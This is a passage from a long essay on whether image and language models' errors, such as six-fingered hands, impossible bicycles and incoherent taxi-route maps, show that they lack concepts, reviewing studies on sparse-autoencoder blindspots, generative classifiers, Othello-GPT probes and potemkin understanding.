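If models get hands wrong because of pose and hidden parts, there is a gap in what they represent, though perhaps a narrow one. A model could represent that something is a hand, where it is and how its visible surfaces slope, but not the jointed structure that connects the fingers in every pose. The idea that viewers judge hands more strictly implies nothing about what the model represents.

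In the strict version of the patch theory, the network doesn't represent hands at all, because the formula has no variable for a hand or for a number of fingers. This may be true of the small networks that the theory describes, but it is doubtful for large generators, whose activations contain information about objects far beyond any small window. In mode interpolation, by contrast, the network must already represent different arrangements for a sample to fall between them, but it doesn't separate the valid arrangements sharply enough.

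Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for concepts that generators leave out. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a large training collection, and had four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) draw new pictures from the same captions. DINOv2 processed all the pictures, and a sparse autoencoder split its activations into 32,000 features, which they treat as concepts. For each concept k, they calculated

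δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real pictures)

where σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Kandinsky also tended to leave out pans, which the other three drew. The exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and the shadow under an animal, which the generators often made almost solid black. The correlation in δ was 0.82 between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, but only 0.41 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and 0.46 between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Kandinsky. Rare concepts tended to have larger discrepancies than common ones.

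Bohacek and colleagues give malformed hands as a reason for their study, but hands are not among the blindspots they report. Their measure isn't well suited to finding this error because it records how strongly a concept appears, not whether it is drawn correctly. A six-fingered hand might activate a "hand" feature as strongly as a normal one. Rarity doesn't explain malformed hands, since photographs of people are common and most include hands.

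Li, Shi and colleagues tried to repair hands and other body parts through further training. They started with generated pictures that people had checked for correct anatomy, and made a damaged copy of each by repainting one body part or altering the skeleton that guided the picture. They then trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, on 10,652 such pairs to favour the intact version. The share of pictures that people judged to have errors fell from 45.2% to 26.8% for FLUX.1-dev and from 97.5% to 85.7% for SDXL.

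Training FLUX on the intact pictures alone reduced errors only from 41.7% to 39.1% by the automated judge's count, while the full method reduced them to 28.9%. This suggests that FLUX already represented much of the necessary structure and that the comparison with damaged copies taught it which arrangements to avoid, though the training could also have added some new structure. SDXL improved much less, perhaps because it lacked more of the structure to begin with. Li, Shi and colleagues note that their method needs a base model whose anatomy is at least roughly plausible.

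To add the structure explicitly, Fu and colleagues trained their hand generator to produce an outline mask together with each picture, in the same denoising process. The share of pictures with the wrong number of fingers fell in all six settings, by between 1.5 and 6.3 percentage points, although the pictures became less like real photographs on a standard measure. The original model therefore either lacked a good outline of the hand or didn't make full use of it. With the mask, about one picture in ten still had the wrong number of fingers.

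## Does a malformed picture show that a concept is missing?

Malformed hands often lead people to a much broader conclusion, that an image model has no concept of a hand and only imitates how hands look. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Anyone who has the concept of a hand knows that a hand normally has five fingers, counting the thumb.
2. Anyone who knows this draws five fingers when asked for an ordinary hand.
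3. The model draws six.
4. Therefore the model doesn't have the concept of a hand.

Inferring a missing concept from a malformed picture assumes that a model that has the concept will draw it correctly. People usually leave this assumption unstated, and it is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. A typist who writes "hte" still knows how to spell "the", and image models may make similar mistakes. FLUX improved after it learned to avoid damaged bodies, which suggests that it already encoded more about bodies than it reliably drew.

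Whether having the concept of a hand requires knowing how many fingers it has depends on what "concept" means. In the everyday sense, a two-year-old who can point to her hands and hold one out when asked has the concept, even if she can't count to five. A stricter sense could require knowing the anatomy, but then the conclusion is only that the model lacks some anatomical knowledge, which is much less than most people who make the argument have in mind.

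It also matters how often the model draws six fingers. Suppose that a model without the concept would get 60% of its hands wrong, and a model with the concept 15%. One bad hand then multiplies the odds that the concept is missing by four. But if the model draws ten hands and two of them are bad, the probabilities of that particular set of results are

without the concept: 0.6² × 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.00024

with the concept: 0.15² × 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.0061

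Together, the ten pictures favour the hypothesis that the model has the concept by about 26 to 1, although someone who saw only the two bad ones would conclude the opposite. These rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because we have no set of models known to have or lack the concept.

### Bicycles, ladders and a bet

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made the best-known case for inferring a lack of understanding from bad pictures. In *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding* (September 2022), he asked separately whether image models draw well, whether their pictures match the prompt, and whether they understand the world that the pictures show. He thought they clearly drew well and sometimes matched the prompt, but he doubted that they understood the world.

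Marcus also thought this was hard to test. Google's Imagen had drawn a coffee cup full of holes without any coffee leaking out, but there is no correct picture of an impossible object, and a human artist might have drawn the same thing. He therefore used prompts that described parts of ordinary objects by what they do, such as "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground". Stable Diffusion and a smaller model, Craiyon, did very badly. When Marcus asked Stable Diffusion for a person with "the parts that hold things" in purple, one of nine further tries was a marginal success.

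However, Stable Diffusion also had trouble with "a white bicycle with green wheels", which names the part without requiring knowledge of its function. A model that can't make the wheels green will also fail to put orange on "the parts that you push with your feet", whether or not it has learned what pedals are for. Failures on the functional prompts therefore couldn't show that the model lacked knowledge of function.

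Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, later repeated these tests on a newer model, ChatGPT-4o, in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). He used seven of Marcus's prompts and ten of his own, such as a rabbit with four ears. If a picture was wrong, he described the problem and let the model try again, up to three tries in total. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of the 17 prompts in November 2024, and it failed on four in July 2025. It now labelled the ladder and the bicycle correctly and coloured the wheels green.

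Three of the four remaining failures were on Marcus's prompts, but they weren't all failures to understand function. For the bicycle with orange pedals, Davis complained that one pedal was hidden and a handlebar pointed the wrong way, but didn't say the model had coloured the wrong part. For the bicycle without wheels, ChatGPT first left the front wheel on and then couldn't draw the chain properly. Davis commented, "Apparently the AI has no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic," but three pictures of one bicycle are weak evidence that the model lacks that concept.

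After Davis had twice objected that the cup with holes was impossible, ChatGPT agreed that the coffee would leak and suggested a cup with decorative holes in its outer wall and a solid liner inside. Davis told it to go ahead, and it drew much the same leaky cup with no visible liner. ChatGPT may only have been repeating Davis when it said the coffee would leak, but the liner was a new and sensible idea. So some part of the system could work out a solution that the picture didn't show.

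The blogger Scott Alexander argued from the start that such errors were temporary. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes his June 2022 bet of $100 with a commenter who thought that following complex prompts would require an "actual internal world model". They agreed on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best model could draw at least three of the scenes correctly in every detail, given ten attempts at each.

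The best models of June 2022 got none of the five right. Three months later, Alexander decided that Imagen had got three right, but independent evaluators accepted only one. They accepted two from DALL-E 3 in January 2024. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT-4o got all five on the first try, and the judge of the bet agreed that Alexander had won.

Marcus reported more failures in *Image generation* (2025). Imagen 4 failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, and it drew a watch incorrectly when asked for one showing 3:20. He noted that watches in advertisements usually show 10:10. To avoid prompts that developers might have trained on, he asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey. It drew a tree growing out of the monkey, and although its reply acknowledged the mistake, it couldn't correct the picture.

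Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. Under the rules of the bet, a model that got a scene right in one picture out of ten would pass that prompt 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the bet tested whether a model could ever draw the scene. Marcus objects that users can't count on a model to interpret a given prompt correctly, even if they can eventually get the picture they want. But four failures in a row are weak evidence that a model can't draw something, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all four times about 32% of the time.

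Alexander's win is strong evidence that the errors of 2022 didn't reflect a permanent limit on AI image generation. It doesn't show that the 2022 models had the relevant concepts, since later models may have acquired them. It also doesn't settle his more general view that "real understanding" is just matching deeper patterns, because he could explain any success or failure by how deep the matched patterns are. ChatGPT-4o still failed when Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admits that the model can access the prompt throughout.

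By 2026, Marcus's examples had become much harder. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, he found that the labels on a picture of a bicycle mixed up a gear and the rear brake, and that the "spoke" label pointed at empty space. A tandem he requested had a handlebar shaped like a saddle. He conceded that the average person couldn't have drawn and labelled the tandem either.

### People who draw impossible bicycles

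Many people also draw bicycles that couldn't work. In *The science of cycology* (2006), the psychologist Rebecca Lawson gave participants a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing. She asked them to add the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain, and then to choose the correct position for each part from four pictures. She counted only errors that would seriously impair a bicycle, such as a chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

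| Participants | Number | At least one error in the drawing (%) | At least one error in multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44 | 40 |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60 | 55 |
| Non-experts who could look at a real bicycle | 58 | 16 | 12 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9 | 13 |

Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled, but nearly all had learned to ride. The hint to think about how a bicycle works didn't help. The group given the hint had a higher error rate, which Lawson attributes mainly to a different mix of participants.

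People in this study made almost as many mistakes on the multiple-choice questions as they did when drawing. This is evidence against the explanation that they know how a bicycle is built but can't draw it. Lawson concludes that most people's understanding of a bicycle is "sketchy and shallow". They know what a bicycle looks like well enough to recognise one, and they can ride it, but many have never learned where the chain goes.

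The study therefore undermines the idea that having a concept of an object requires knowing its structure. If a broken chain shows that ChatGPT has no concept of a bicycle, then about two in five people in Lawson's first group had none either. It would be more reasonable to say that ChatGPT and these people lack a particular piece of knowledge about bicycles.

But Lawson's results are relevant only to mistakes about parts such as chains and brakes, where people's own knowledge is patchy. They don't explain why Stable Diffusion failed at labelling wheels, which almost any adult can point to, or why models draw hands with six fingers, since almost nobody thinks that people have six.

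The same mistake also looks stranger in a polished picture. Most people who misplace a bicycle chain draw it with wobbly lines, so we blame the error on poor sketching. Image models draw gleaming spokes and convincing tyres around an impossible chain, which people hardly ever do. The Magnet's *Why is it so hard to draw a bike from memory?* describes how the designer Gianluca Gimini asked friends to draw bicycles from memory, then turned their sketches into realistic 3D renderings. This gave ordinary human errors the same finish as errors by an image model.

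### Producing and recognising

One way to check whether a bad drawing reflects missing knowledge is to test the knowledge without asking for a drawing, as Lawson did. In people, recognising a good example is usually easier than producing one. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that AI models often have the opposite profile. If g measures how well someone performs a task t by producing an answer, and u measures how well they understand such answers, the hypothesis is

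if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. In other words, a person who could produce work as good as the model's would understand it considerably better. To measure understanding, they asked models to choose the correct answer from several candidates, or to answer questions about something that a model had generated.

In the text tests, the results often supported the hypothesis. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at producing answers and worse at choosing them. In the image tests, Midjourney produced the pictures, and a separate network, OpenCLIP, had to pick the one that matched a description. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100% to about 69% when the wrong pictures were similar to the right one, while people did well in both cases.

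The image experiments are much weaker evidence than the text experiments because they used different networks for producing and recognising pictures, so OpenCLIP's mistakes are no evidence of what Midjourney represents. West and colleagues also assumed, rather than measured, that ordinary people would produce worse pictures than Midjourney. Midjourney matched the prompts less often than the recognition networks picked the right picture, and people, too, are usually better at recognising pictures than producing them.

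A better test uses one network for both tasks. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, did this by turning diffusion models into classifiers. They added noise to a picture x and had the model remove it several times, each time with a prompt for a different category, such as "A bad photo of a dog". The chosen category is the y that gives the smallest

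average of w(t) · ‖x − x̂(xₜ, y, t)‖²

Here xₜ is the noisy picture, x̂ is the model's estimate of the clean one, and w(t) is the weight given to each noise level. If the model restores the picture best when the prompt mentions a dog, it has classified the picture as a dog.

They then used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a dog's outline filled with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the number of decisions that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. For example, if a model classifies 70 pictures by shape, 5 by texture and 25 as something else, its shape bias is 70/75, or 93%. Stable Diffusion's shape bias was 93% and Imagen's was 99%, compared with an average of 96% for people and 21% for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

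This is evidence against the idea that diffusion models recognise things only by small patches of texture. However, Jaini and colleagues found that much of the effect may come from the noise. When they added diffusion-style noise to ResNet-50's training and test pictures, its shape bias rose to 78%, although it became less accurate. Noise hides fine texture more than outlines, so a network can come to rely on shape without learning to generate anything. A model can also prefer outlines without knowing how many fingers a hand has, since a six-fingered hand has roughly the outline of a normal one.

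In one case, the same diffusion models that were much worse than people at recognising rotated objects also struggled to draw an upside-down dog. Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation when a network has trouble both recognising and producing the same thing. Nobody seems to have compared the two abilities for hands. Researchers could take photographs of normal hands, add a finger to half of them, and check whether a model restores the unaltered ones more accurately. If it did, its six-fingered drawings wouldn't be due to a complete lack of information about which hands are normal.

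There is some evidence that models can draw hands well but count fingers badly. Generated hands had improved a great deal by 2025, but four leading multimodal models miscounted the fingers in a picture that showed eight. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten, and ChatGPT-4o answered twelve. This was one informal test with one picture, and not all of these models generate images themselves. The three that answered ten may have relied on the usual number of fingers on two hands. A model could likewise draw normal hands because they are common, without being able to count the fingers in a picture.

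### Missing or unreliable?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests current models' visual perception much more systematically. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects alone for 23%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions, also reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

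The exam doesn't test image generation, but its method addresses the same problem as the argument about hands: whether a failure shows that an ability is missing or only that it is unreliable. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four of them picked at random include at least one correct answer, and the chance that all four are correct, are

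at least one correct: 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

all four correct: C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 1 on the first measure but only 0.33 on the second. With three correct answers, it scores 1 and 0. Alexander's bet used something like the first measure, while Marcus's complaint about reliability is closer to the second.

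Kelly and colleagues also wrote four versions of each question, for example with different objects but the same task. If a model lacked an ability altogether, it should tend to fail all four versions. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four answers right on 93.8% of individual versions. If its failures were independent, it would get everything right on 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of the sets of four versions. If they were all concentrated in the same sets, the figure would be close to 93.8%. The actual figure was 80.5%, much closer to the figure for independent failures. For the 12 best models, most of the sets with any failure had failures on only one version.

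But these failures were partly systematic. About half of the shortfall came from versions that a model got wrong all six times, and different models often failed on the same version. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems. Something about that picture or question must have been difficult, even though the models could usually do the task. Partly hidden objects repeatedly caused errors, as they seem to when image models draw hands.

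The exam also shows why how hard people find a question is a poor guide to what a model lacks. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues considered for the exam, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, while the order was reversed for models. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the researchers deliberately wrote questions that made models fail. When a person gets an easy question wrong, we reasonably suspect a serious gap, because people who can do harder things of the same kind can nearly always do the easy ones. A model can solve difficult mathematics and still miscount mugs, so that assumption doesn't hold for it.

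The same design would work for image generators. Researchers could ask a model for many pictures of a hand in each of four poses: waving, pointing, holding a cup and gripping a rope. If nearly all the errors occurred with the cup and the rope, the model would probably lack some knowledge of how fingers fit around objects. If every prompt produced mostly good hands and a few bad ones, unreliable drawing would be a better explanation than a missing concept.

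### When a good picture misleads

The opposite mistake is to infer from a good picture that the model represents its subject well. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that have the same architecture and draw the same picture of a skull. One was bred on Picbreeder and the other was trained to copy its output, but only the first seems to represent the skull as a skull.

The skull is nearly symmetrical. In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist through the later ones, so the same information helps to draw both sides. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the last layer, and the left and right sides are drawn largely separately. Kumar and colleagues call this split, together with interference between features that should be independent, a fractured entangled representation.

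Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network every such change produces a meaningless distortion.

This example is stronger than an ordinary case of one good picture. These networks take only pixel positions as input, so the skull picture shows a network's output for every possible input, and no test of the outputs could tell the two networks apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation as two representations that are equivalent when we only observe them but differ when we intervene. Bau and colleagues' door experiment and Chen and colleagues' edits to Stable Diffusion's activations are therefore more informative than the quality of those models' pictures.

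Kumar and colleagues suspect that large image models have the same problem. In 2025, they asked GPT-4o for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and it succeeded every time. When they changed "man" to "ape", it always failed, for example by adding two thumbs or leaving out a finger. The pictures of men show that GPT-4o has a concept of an extra thumb, so its failures with apes don't mean that the concept is missing. Kumar and colleagues infer that it has separate procedures for human and ape hands, where one general rule would do. But it may just be worse at ape hands, which appear in far fewer photographs. Asking it for normal ape hands would help to separate these explanations.

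One reason to be cautious about generalising from the skulls is that general rules are more useful to a network trained on many pictures. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough examples might produce a unified representation, but they think more data might also just add more special cases. They point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could add up both. The improvement doesn't show whether GPT-4 had a unified representation or just more special cases.

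The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ordinary training. People using Picbreeder may have favoured networks whose pictures changed in orderly ways, and the skull was one of the site's notable successes among a vast number of shapeless blobs. The experiment shows that an orderly network can exist and that ordinary training can fail to produce one, but not how often this failure occurs in large models.

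Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network looked disorganised only because they had examined its units one at a time. A regular feature could be spread over several units and become visible only in the right combination of them. They therefore looked at the main combined patterns in each layer, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

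Stable Diffusion's internal depth signal is a partial counterexample. Chen and colleagues' linear probe predicted depth for prompts it had not been fitted to. If the model had encoded depth in unrelated ways for cars and hotel rooms, such a small probe should have done badly on at least one of them. This is evidence of a shared code for depth, at least for reading it out, but it doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion has anything as orderly for the fingers of a hand.

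## Why are errors in pictures read differently from errors in text?

People who take a six-fingered hand as proof that an image model lacks a concept are often more lenient about text. When a language model gives the wrong year for a battle, they say it made a mistake or made something up. Image models may be worse at forming concepts, but pictures and sentences also expose errors differently, so people could judge two equally capable models differently.

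### A hand holding a cup

Suppose someone asks a language model and an image model to depict a woman holding a cup of tea. The language model writes, "She wrapped her hand around the cup." The sentence doesn't specify which hand she used, how many fingers touch the cup or whether the cup has a handle, and the reader imagines a normal hand. The image model has to give every pixel a colour, so its picture has to show where each visible finger begins and ends, which side the thumb is on and how much of the cup the fingers cover.

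A model can get any of these details wrong. If it gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, a sentence that specifies three details will be entirely correct 97% of the time (0.99³). A picture with 100 details that a viewer could check will be entirely correct only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an image model could seem much less accurate than a language model with the same accuracy per detail.

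Pictures usually have to specify more detail than text, but the difference is one of degree. An image model can leave three fingers out of view behind the cup, and a language model has to be specific if the prompt asks which fingers touch the handle and in what order. A fair comparison would ask both models for the same details.

Scientific calculations are one case where a language model has to commit to a specific interpretation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that correctly label a quantity in a program's comments as the average over a layer, then use it in the calculation as if it were a flow through the surface, so a reader who saw only the comment would think the model had understood the quantity.

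The same study included traps, which are variants of a problem on which the standard method no longer works. Even after solving the original problem, models failed the trap at rates ranging from 36% for the weakest of nine configurations to 3% for the strongest. Several models gave exactly the wrong numbers that the researchers had predicted the standard method would produce. So language models also make errors that would go unnoticed in vague prose, although the best models of 2026 make far fewer of them.

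### Errors that people notice

People can see at a glance whether a hand is drawn correctly, but they have to look up the date of a battle to check it. Suppose that 10% of an image model's pictures and 10% of a language model's sentences contain an error, and that people notice 90% of the bad pictures and 20% of the false sentences. The image model will seem to fail 9% of the time and the language model 2%.

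Good style can also make a weak answer look strong. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, paid workers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones because they were longer, more elegant and more informative, but a false answer can also be long and elegant. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a story that read well, about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house. The problem appeared only when someone asked about the story and GPT-4 wrote that it mentioned only one design.

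Whether people notice an error depends on whether they automatically check the rule it breaks. They often miss inconsistent shadows in a picture, but almost everyone notices when a limerick doesn't rhyme.

A sixth finger also looks like a deeper failure than a false date, because it breaks a rule about hands in general. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of rules that applies to many cases, such as the rules for a haiku. Lincoln's year of birth, by contrast, is a single fact. Someone who gets it wrong may never have learned it, but everyone knows how many fingers a hand has. The right comparison for a malformed hand is therefore text that breaks a rule, rather than text that gets a date wrong.

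### Do words supply the structure?

Another proposed difference is that words already encode human concepts. The word "hand" covers a fist, a waving hand and a hand holding a cup. A language model gets this grouping from its training text, whereas an image model has to learn it from pixels. If this is right, a fluent sentence about a hand is weaker evidence of an internal model of hands than a good picture of one.

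Research on geography in language models allows a test of this idea. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of about 40,000 places through the Llama-2 language models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the coordinates (R² = 0.911). It did much worse on places within New York City (R² = 0.359), most of them rather obscure. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (R² = 0.835).

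A probe can score well even if the model has no map, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. If the activations encode only which country a place is in, the probe can learn the average coordinates for each country and put Lille and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France. It would still score well, because most of the variation in coordinates is between countries.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measure the error for a place as the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.

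*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how much of this result needs a language model. It used static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. These vectors reproduced much of the result for places and dates. The language models did better, sometimes by a lot, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Their advantage was smaller in ordering places within a country, which is what a map would add. When the researchers used static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, so that no name could refer to two places, the vectors matched a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on location.

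*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how such structure can get into word vectors. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, and December is as close to January as January is to February. The study proves that word-embedding models trained on such statistics arrange the months in a circle. By the same reasoning, historical years form a curve and places form a curved sheet. Larger language models show the same shapes.

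Language models therefore borrow a good deal of structure from words, but that structure can still be useful. If word statistics place Lille north of Marseille, a model can use that fact to answer questions, and the study on symmetry argues that models do use the geometry in their computations. Image models borrow from words too, since most of them learn from captions. A model can learn from the word "hand" in captions that a fist and an open palm belong together, but not where the fingers go.

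Depth is harder to copy from text, because captions rarely give the distance to each part of a scene. Being able to read depth from Stable Diffusion's activations is therefore better evidence that a network learned structure on its own than being able to read a map from a language model's activations.

### Which kind of model should researchers study?

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) recommends looking inside networks trained on data from physical systems, ideally images or video. A year earlier, he had explained why he wanted interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to focus mostly on image models, and had called the field's concentration on language models a mistake.

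Wentworth argues that pixels have a simpler relationship to physical things than words do. If a researcher finds that a language model's activations link "human" and "dog", that is a fact about two words, and working out what it implies about people and dogs is a difficult problem. If an image generator links the person in a picture to the dog, the researcher can infer fairly directly where dogs tend to be in relation to people. Finding this link also requires working out how the model builds up a dog from simpler patterns, which is what Wentworth most wants to understand.

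Several people disagreed in the comments. One called images a mess, because each is a grid of colours showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle, while text is cleaner and maps more naturally onto concepts that people understand. The commenter argued that a picture of a chair is of little use for reasoning until something has recognised the chair, whereas text already names it. Wentworth replied that this recognition step is one of the main things researchers need to understand. Another commenter thought that the choice between images and text hardly matters yet, since the general laws of how networks learn are probably much the same for both.

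Supporters of work on image models have made other arguments for it. Image models are much smaller than language models that are about as impressive. Researchers can also sometimes know exactly what the right image is, for example by rendering a scene from a 3D model, whereas nobody knows the correct probabilities for the next word. Finally, people recognise many patterns in pictures that they have no names for, so studying pictures may discourage researchers from looking only for concepts they can already name.

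The two sides are partly answering different questions. Text is poorly suited to studying how a network forms the concept of a hand, because the word is already in the data, but it is more convenient for studying what the network does with the concept afterwards. Wentworth's argument, though, probably overstates how simple it is to get from pixels to objects. A large hand far away and a small one nearby can produce the same pixels, so an image model has to infer distance from indirect cues.

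Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had already tried to put the idea into practice. In late 2023 and early 2024, they spent three to four months working on an image editor based on "natural latents". Roughly, a natural latent is information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for what those parts have in common. In a picture of a hand, the skin tone might be one. We can infer it from any finger, and once we know it, seeing the colour of one finger helps us little in predicting the colour of the next. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to find such variables inside an existing image generator, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head.

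The project did not work very well, and the researchers came to consider it a major mistake because it had also taught them little. Wentworth said the results were about as good as those of his earlier experiment on a small handwritten-digit network, where he had been satisfied with moving anything in any natural way. The results are only weak evidence against the theory, and even weaker evidence against the idea that image models represent objects, because the researchers had chosen the easiest and crudest option at every step.

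Other methods have done better at this kind of editing. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts* shows an app that changes an image model's activations in chosen regions of the picture. Users can add objects, drag them around, turn a sailboat into a ship with large sails, or make a dragon open its mouth. These are Goodfire's own examples, so they show that such edits are possible but not how often they succeed.

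In his 2025 update, Wentworth still prefers images and video but doesn't mention the editor or a second image-generator project that was under way at the end of 2024. He and Lorell had by then shifted their main focus to finding the next theoretical step after natural latents.

### Board games and street maps

Researchers have run experiments on language models similar to the depth experiments on Stable Diffusion. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model never received a board or the rules. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so the input didn't show that C4 is next to C5.

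After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

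| Network | Linear probe (% wrong) | Nonlinear probe (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe was powerful enough that it might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the activations, but it did badly on the network with random weights. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the new board. The predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that could never occur in a real game.

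*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes do work when they predict whether each Othello disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. These labels suit the model's task because the same rules then apply on every turn. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned similar features of the board.

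The intervention on Othello-GPT is stronger evidence than the one on Stable Diffusion because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should change, while no such rules determine how a street should look after someone changes the model's internal depth values for a car. This advantage comes from the game rather than from the use of symbols, since ordinary text has no complete set of rules either. Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence about what next-token training can produce, but much weaker evidence about what a chatbot represents.

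A model can also produce good sequences from an incoherent internal representation of the world. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave legal turns. On any real map, if two routes end at the same junction, the same onward routes must be possible from both, but the models often violated this requirement. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions and found nonexistent streets, including some that would be impossible. The models also performed badly when detours were introduced.

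The reconstructed street map is a close textual counterpart of a malformed picture. Each turn is plausible, like each finger on a six-fingered hand, but the whole is impossible. A passenger following one set of directions might never notice the problem, but anyone who saw the map would. This supports the idea that people judge image models more harshly partly because inconsistencies are easier to see in pictures.

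In a second study, from 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested which assumptions shape how a model learns a new task from a little data. They trained a transformer on planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions well. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and different samples of data led to different false laws. On Othello, models tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even if the discs were arranged differently.

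The Othello result is compatible with the success of the probes, because a network can contain enough information to reconstruct the whole board and still generalise mainly from the part it needs for predicting moves. Stable Diffusion might likewise encode depth accurately enough for a probe to read, yet rely on two-dimensional layout when it learns something new. A similar test would fine-tune an image generator on a few examples of a task that depends on distance, such as adding fog, and check whether the generator still made distant objects fainter when their size and position in the frame made them look close.

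### Is potemkin understanding the six-fingered hand of text?

Mancoridis and colleagues give an example of a text error that is much like a malformed hand in a generated image. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then recognised, when asked, that the words didn't rhyme.

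They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Let x be any text relevant to a concept, such as a definition or an example, and let f(x) be 1 if someone treats it as correct and 0 otherwise. The true concept is f*. A keystone S is a small set of questions that people answer correctly only if they have the whole concept. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f(x) ≠ f*(x) for some other x

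Exams work on people because human misunderstandings follow patterns. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake. If models misunderstand in less orderly ways, a correct definition is much weaker evidence of what else they can do.

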